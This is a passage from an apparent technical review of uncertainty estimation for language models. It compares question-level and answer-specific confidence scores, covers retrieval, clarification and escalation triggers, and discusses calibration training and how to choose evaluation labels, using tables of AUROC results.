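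The same is true of agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by searching, calling other programs and reading the results. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that confidence in the final output comes too late, because an early mistake has already affected every later step. An agent needs an estimate at each step, based on the history so far, which takes the place of x. They add that the estimate should address whether intervening now would change the outcome, as well as how likely the task is to fail.

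Abstention can require scoring either the question or a specific answer, depending on whether an answer has been written yet. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes two designs. In one, the model learns to choose between answering and abstaining. In the other, a separate selector decides whether to show an answer the model has already written. The selector has an answer to score, so it should use an answer-specific score, while a system that declines before writing an answer can only use a question-level score.

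*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measures this kind of early preference. It divides the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention and all other tokens, then compares how strongly the model favours its top token in each group before it writes anything. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state at the same point to predict whether its answer would be correct, but these generalised poorly to questions that need mathematical reasoning.

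### Internal Confidence

Chen and colleagues ask a model whether it can answer a question and use the probability of "Yes" to predict whether its greedy answer will be right. Internal Confidence refines this probability in two steps, without any training or text generation.

1. Each layer of the model produces an internal state for each token it reads. Normally, only the last layer's state is converted into token probabilities. Chen and colleagues apply the same conversion to every layer and keep only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", rescaled to add up to 1.
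2. A weighted average combines the resulting values of P(Yes). The weights are highest at the last layer and last token, and fall in proportion to exp(−d²) at a distance of d layers or tokens.

By this formula, the last layer has about 72% of the weight and the one before it 27%. Averaging raised mean AUROC across three datasets from 0.555 with plain P(Yes) to 0.642 for Llama-8B, and from 0.609 to 0.671 for Qwen-14B. It made no difference for the smallest model, Phi-3.8B.

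The next table compares Internal Confidence with methods that first generate answers, using Qwen-14B. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.723 | 0.663 | 0.600 | 133–152 |
| Continuous cluster count | 0.781 | 0.657 | 0.567 | 12–154 |
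| Perplexity of the answer | 0.751 | 0.715 | 0.655 | 6–13 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.769 | 0.703 | 0.685 | 3–25 |

Chen and colleagues write that Internal Confidence had the best AUROC on GSM8K, but in their results the probability of the answer's text scored higher. They acknowledge elsewhere that Internal Confidence lags behind methods that generate answers. The best method on TriviaQA, the continuous cluster count, also scores the question, so this gap is not evidence against doing so. Internal Confidence takes only a fraction of a second, but it lacks the information in generated answers.

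Self-assessment also works poorly on misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, plain P(Yes) had an AUROC of 0.396 for Phi-3.8B and 0.433 for Llama-8B, so these models tended to be more confident about the questions they got wrong. Internal Confidence reached 0.564 and 0.632, but only after Chen and colleagues used 100 marked questions to move the centre of the weights to a middle layer.

They then used the score to decide when Phi-3.8B needed help with a TriviaQA question. If its Internal Confidence was above a threshold, it answered alone. Otherwise, it received web search results or, in a second experiment, handed the question to Llama-8B. At some thresholds, the system used this help less often without losing accuracy. However, the rule assumes that help will work wherever the model would fail alone.

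### When help does not help

That assumption often fails for retrieval. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) counts the questions a model got right only with retrieved passages (rescued) and those it got right only without them (harmed). The results below are for TriviaQA with five passages. "Supplied" means the passages came from a small pool that was provided with each question and usually contained the answer.

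| Model | Source of passages | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Supplied | 0.541 | 0.841 | 0.337 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 0.541 | 0.555 | 0.147 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | 0.682 | 0.616 | 0.092 | 0.158 |

The two Qwen3-8B rows have the same questions and the same answers without retrieval, so any score of the model's initial uncertainty would be identical in both. But the benefit of retrieving is 30 percentage points in one row and about 1 in the other.

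Dong and colleagues had the model write a greedy answer first, and retrieved passages if the answer's length-adjusted log-probability was low. With a budget of one passage for every two questions, accuracy in all seven settings was 0.010 to 0.075 higher than under the best policy that ignored the question. But using confidence to choose between one passage and five worked little better than chance. Writing the first answer also took nearly as long as answering with one passage, and at equal running time the gains with supplied passages disappeared. A score that doesn't need a first answer would avoid most of that delay.

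Retrieval may not need more elaborate triggers. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) reports that uncertainty scores outperformed purpose-built retrieval methods on single-lookup questions and roughly matched them on multi-lookup questions, with less computation. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) includes the continuous cluster count among the triggers it uses for comparison.

A system cannot decide whether to ask for clarification from a single uncertainty score. Take the question "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?", from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous search queries. The answer is Merry Clayton for the recording and Lisa Fischer for the tour. A model that names each singer half the time has an entropy of 0.69, and so does a model that is guessing between two names. The system should ask the user which version they mean in the first case and abstain or search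 in the second.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, therefore showed models ten of their own sampled answers and asked them to choose whether to clarify, abstain or answer. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 40.1% to between 58.8% and 63.8%, depending on the prompt. When it made the same choice without seeing the samples, its accuracy was 42.8%. These figures exclude questions on which the model abstained, and abstention produced most of Qwen3's gain. The models still had difficulty distinguishing when to clarify from when to abstain.

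### Sending a question to a larger model

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* tests whether the semantic entropy of a small model's answers can predict when to call a large one. The models were Gemma-3 with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and the main test used 250 GSM8K problems. The small model answered each problem ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and its official reply came from the largest meaning cluster. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

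| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model right** | 71 | 22 |
| **Small model wrong** | 50 | 107 |

The study scored the same entropies against three targets. Their AUROC was 0.871 for predicting that the small model was wrong, 0.734 for predicting that escalation would correct an error, and 0.639 for predicting that the large model would be wrong.

The counts explain most of the fall from 0.871 to 0.734. The large model could correct only 50 of the small model's 157 errors. A perfect detector of the small model's errors that gave all 157 the same high score would rank each of those 50 above the 93 problems the small model got right and tie it with the other 107 errors, for an AUROC of (93 + 53.5)/200, or 0.73. Entropy did about as well as this detector. To do much better, a score would need to distinguish the errors the large model can correct from those it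 cannot, and the small model's answers give only indirect evidence of the difference. On a second sample of 150 problems, the first two AUROCs were 0.863 and 0.648.

The most important of several controls used the question's difficulty as a rival score. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.839 and 0.830, so entropy had no consistent advantage there. On GSM8K, difficulty measured by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution reached only 0.649, compared with 0.871 for entropy.

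Another control was to calculate how much a perfect router could gain over always calling the large model. That gain is the share of problems that only the small model gets right, which was 8.8% on GSM8K (22 of 250) but only 2.1% on the artificial problems. On a third dataset, PopQA, both models got 72% of the questions wrong in a preliminary check because they lacked the facts. Retrieval would help more with such questions than a larger model would.

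On GSM8K, sending the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for sending the same number at random and 48.4% for always using the large model. But if a small-model answer costs 1 unit and a large-model answer costs 12, ten samples plus the large-model calls cost 16.7 units per problem, more than the 12 units for always using the large model. With five samples, the cost fell to 11.6 units and accuracy was 52.0%. Looking up how the models had done on similar past questions needed no samples and cost 6.8 units, but its AUROC for the small model's errors was only 0.607.

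### Training a model to state its uncertainty

A model can also learn to report a question-level score without drawing samples each time. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this on questions from TriviaQA and NQ.

1. **Measure the spread.** They sampled answers to each question x at temperature 1, converted them into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and built a table of similarities between them. The score S(x) is the entropy of the table's eigenvalues after scaling them to add up to 1. If similarity is all or nothing, these eigenvalues are the cluster shares, so S(x) would be 0.90 for the Australian question, the same as semantic entropy.
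2. **Convert it to a probability.** They generated one more answer per question at temperature 0.1 and marked it. Platt scaling then fitted a curve, u_cal(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(A·S(x) + B))), choosing A and B so that the result matched how often these answers were wrong.
3. **Train the model.** The model read a question together with an answer it had already given, ŷ, wrote a short reflection, and stated the probability u(x, ŷ) that the answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, used the reward 1 − max(0.05, |u(x, ŷ) − u_cal(x)|).

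In the second step, graded answers help set the curve, but u_cal(x) is still one number for the whole question. The third step turns that number into a claim about one answer, because the model must judge ŷ but is rewarded for how close it comes to u_cal(x), which does not depend on ŷ.

Suppose the curve converts the Australian question's entropy into an uncertainty of 0.45. The model would earn the highest reward by stating about 0.45 after either "Canberra" or "Sydney". If each answer's probability of being right equaled its share, the correct uncertainties would be 0.40 for "Canberra" and 0.70 for "Sydney". The model might still learn to report more uncertainty after an unusual answer, because such answers are more common on high-entropy questions, but the reward gives it no other incentive to state different values for the two answers.

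Jenane and colleagues compared their entropy-based reward with one based on the Brier rule, 1 − (u − z)², where z is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The Brier reward is highest on average when u is the probability that the particular answer is wrong, so it is better suited to an answer-specific claim. The Brier version had a slightly higher AUROC on new TriviaQA and NQ questions (0.834 against 0.815), and the two were almost equal on GSM8K. But the entropy version had a much smaller calibration error, the average gap between stated uncertainty and actual error rate. Its error was 7.2 percentage points against 15.7 on TriviaQA and NQ, and 3.2 against 33.3 on GSM8K.

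A model can be well calibrated without judging the answer. If 45% of the answers to a group of questions are wrong, a model that states an uncertainty of 0.45 for every answer is perfectly calibrated on that group. The test also used answers generated at temperature 0.1, so it could rarely have included two different answers to one question. A better check would be to give the trained model "Canberra" and "Sydney" as answers to the same question and see whether its stated uncertainty changes.

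### Which label to use

A question-level score should be tested against the chance that the deployed system's reply will be correct. For a system that always replies greedily, this label is 1 if the answer it would give is correct and 0 otherwise. If the system samples its replies, the answer does not exist when the decision is made, so the best available label is expected accuracy at the temperature and other settings the system uses.

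The choice can reverse a decision. Suppose a stronger model is right 80% of the time on each of two questions. In the first, the earlier example, the greedy answer is Sydney but 65% of samples mean Canberra. In the second, the greedy answer is right but only 40% of samples agree with it.

| | Greedy reply: chance of being right | Sampled reply: chance of being right | Gain from escalation, greedy | Gain from escalation, sampled |
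|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Second question | 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

A system that can escalate only one question should escalate the first if it decodes greedily and the second if it samples. A score that correctly predicts expected accuracy would lead the greedy system to escalate the wrong question, and a score that predicts greedy correctness would do the same for the sampling system.

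Expected accuracy takes more work to measure. Grading one random reply per question gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy for each question. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) instead runs each decoding method several times on each mathematics problem and uses the fraction of right answers as the label. With ten samples and a true accuracy of 0.65, the standard deviation of that fraction is still 0.15. The paper keeps a separate label for each decoding method because the chance of solving a problem can differ between methods.

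Where the decision is to seek help, the label should include what the help achieves. The table matches labels to uses.

| Decision | Kind of score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Decline before answering | Question-level | Chance that the system's reply would be right |
| Retrieve documents | Question-level | That chance with documents, minus the chance without |
| Ask for clarification | Question-level | That chance after asking, minus the chance without asking |
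| Call a larger model | Question-level | The larger model's chance, minus the smaller one's |
| Show or withhold a finished answer | Answer-specific | Whether that answer is right |
| Choose between several answers | Answer-specific | Whether each answer is right |

### The argument that one greedy answer is enough

A deployed system normally gives one answer to a question, so defenders of the usual test can argue that a test needs only one answer. This is a good argument if the system decodes greedily, with the same model, prompt and settings as in the test, and if the user needs to know only whether to trust that answer. Scoring other samples would then measure errors that no user sees, and would penalize an uncertainty score that correctly predicts whether the greedy answer is correct.

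A system that gives one answer may sample it instead of giving the greedy answer. Baan and colleagues, for example, generated the replies shown to users with each model's recommended temperature and token-selection settings. A test of a system that samples its replies could still mark one answer per question, but it should draw that answer with the system's own settings.

The argument fails when a user asks for a second reply. A system that samples its answers might say "Canberra" first and "Sydney" next. If it used a single score for the question and showed a 60% chance of being right beside each answer, the chances would add up to 120%, which is impossible because at most one of the answers is right. A test that uses greedy decoding cannot detect this problem because it produces only one answer per question.

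Scoring only the question also fails when a system generates several candidate answers and returns one. A question-level score can help decide how many candidates to generate, because a question with consistent answers needs fewer. Choosing among the candidates requires a score for each one, and the test should grade every candidate the system might return.

The mismatch is greatest when someone else wrote the answer, as when a model checks a student's work or a claim in a document. Suppose the model names Canberra in all ten samples, and the student has written "Melbourne". The entropy is 0, which would normally be a reason to trust the answer, but here the model's consistency is evidence that the student is wrong. An evaluation for this use needs right and wrong answers from the people or systems whose work the model will check, and a score that compares each answer with the model's own.
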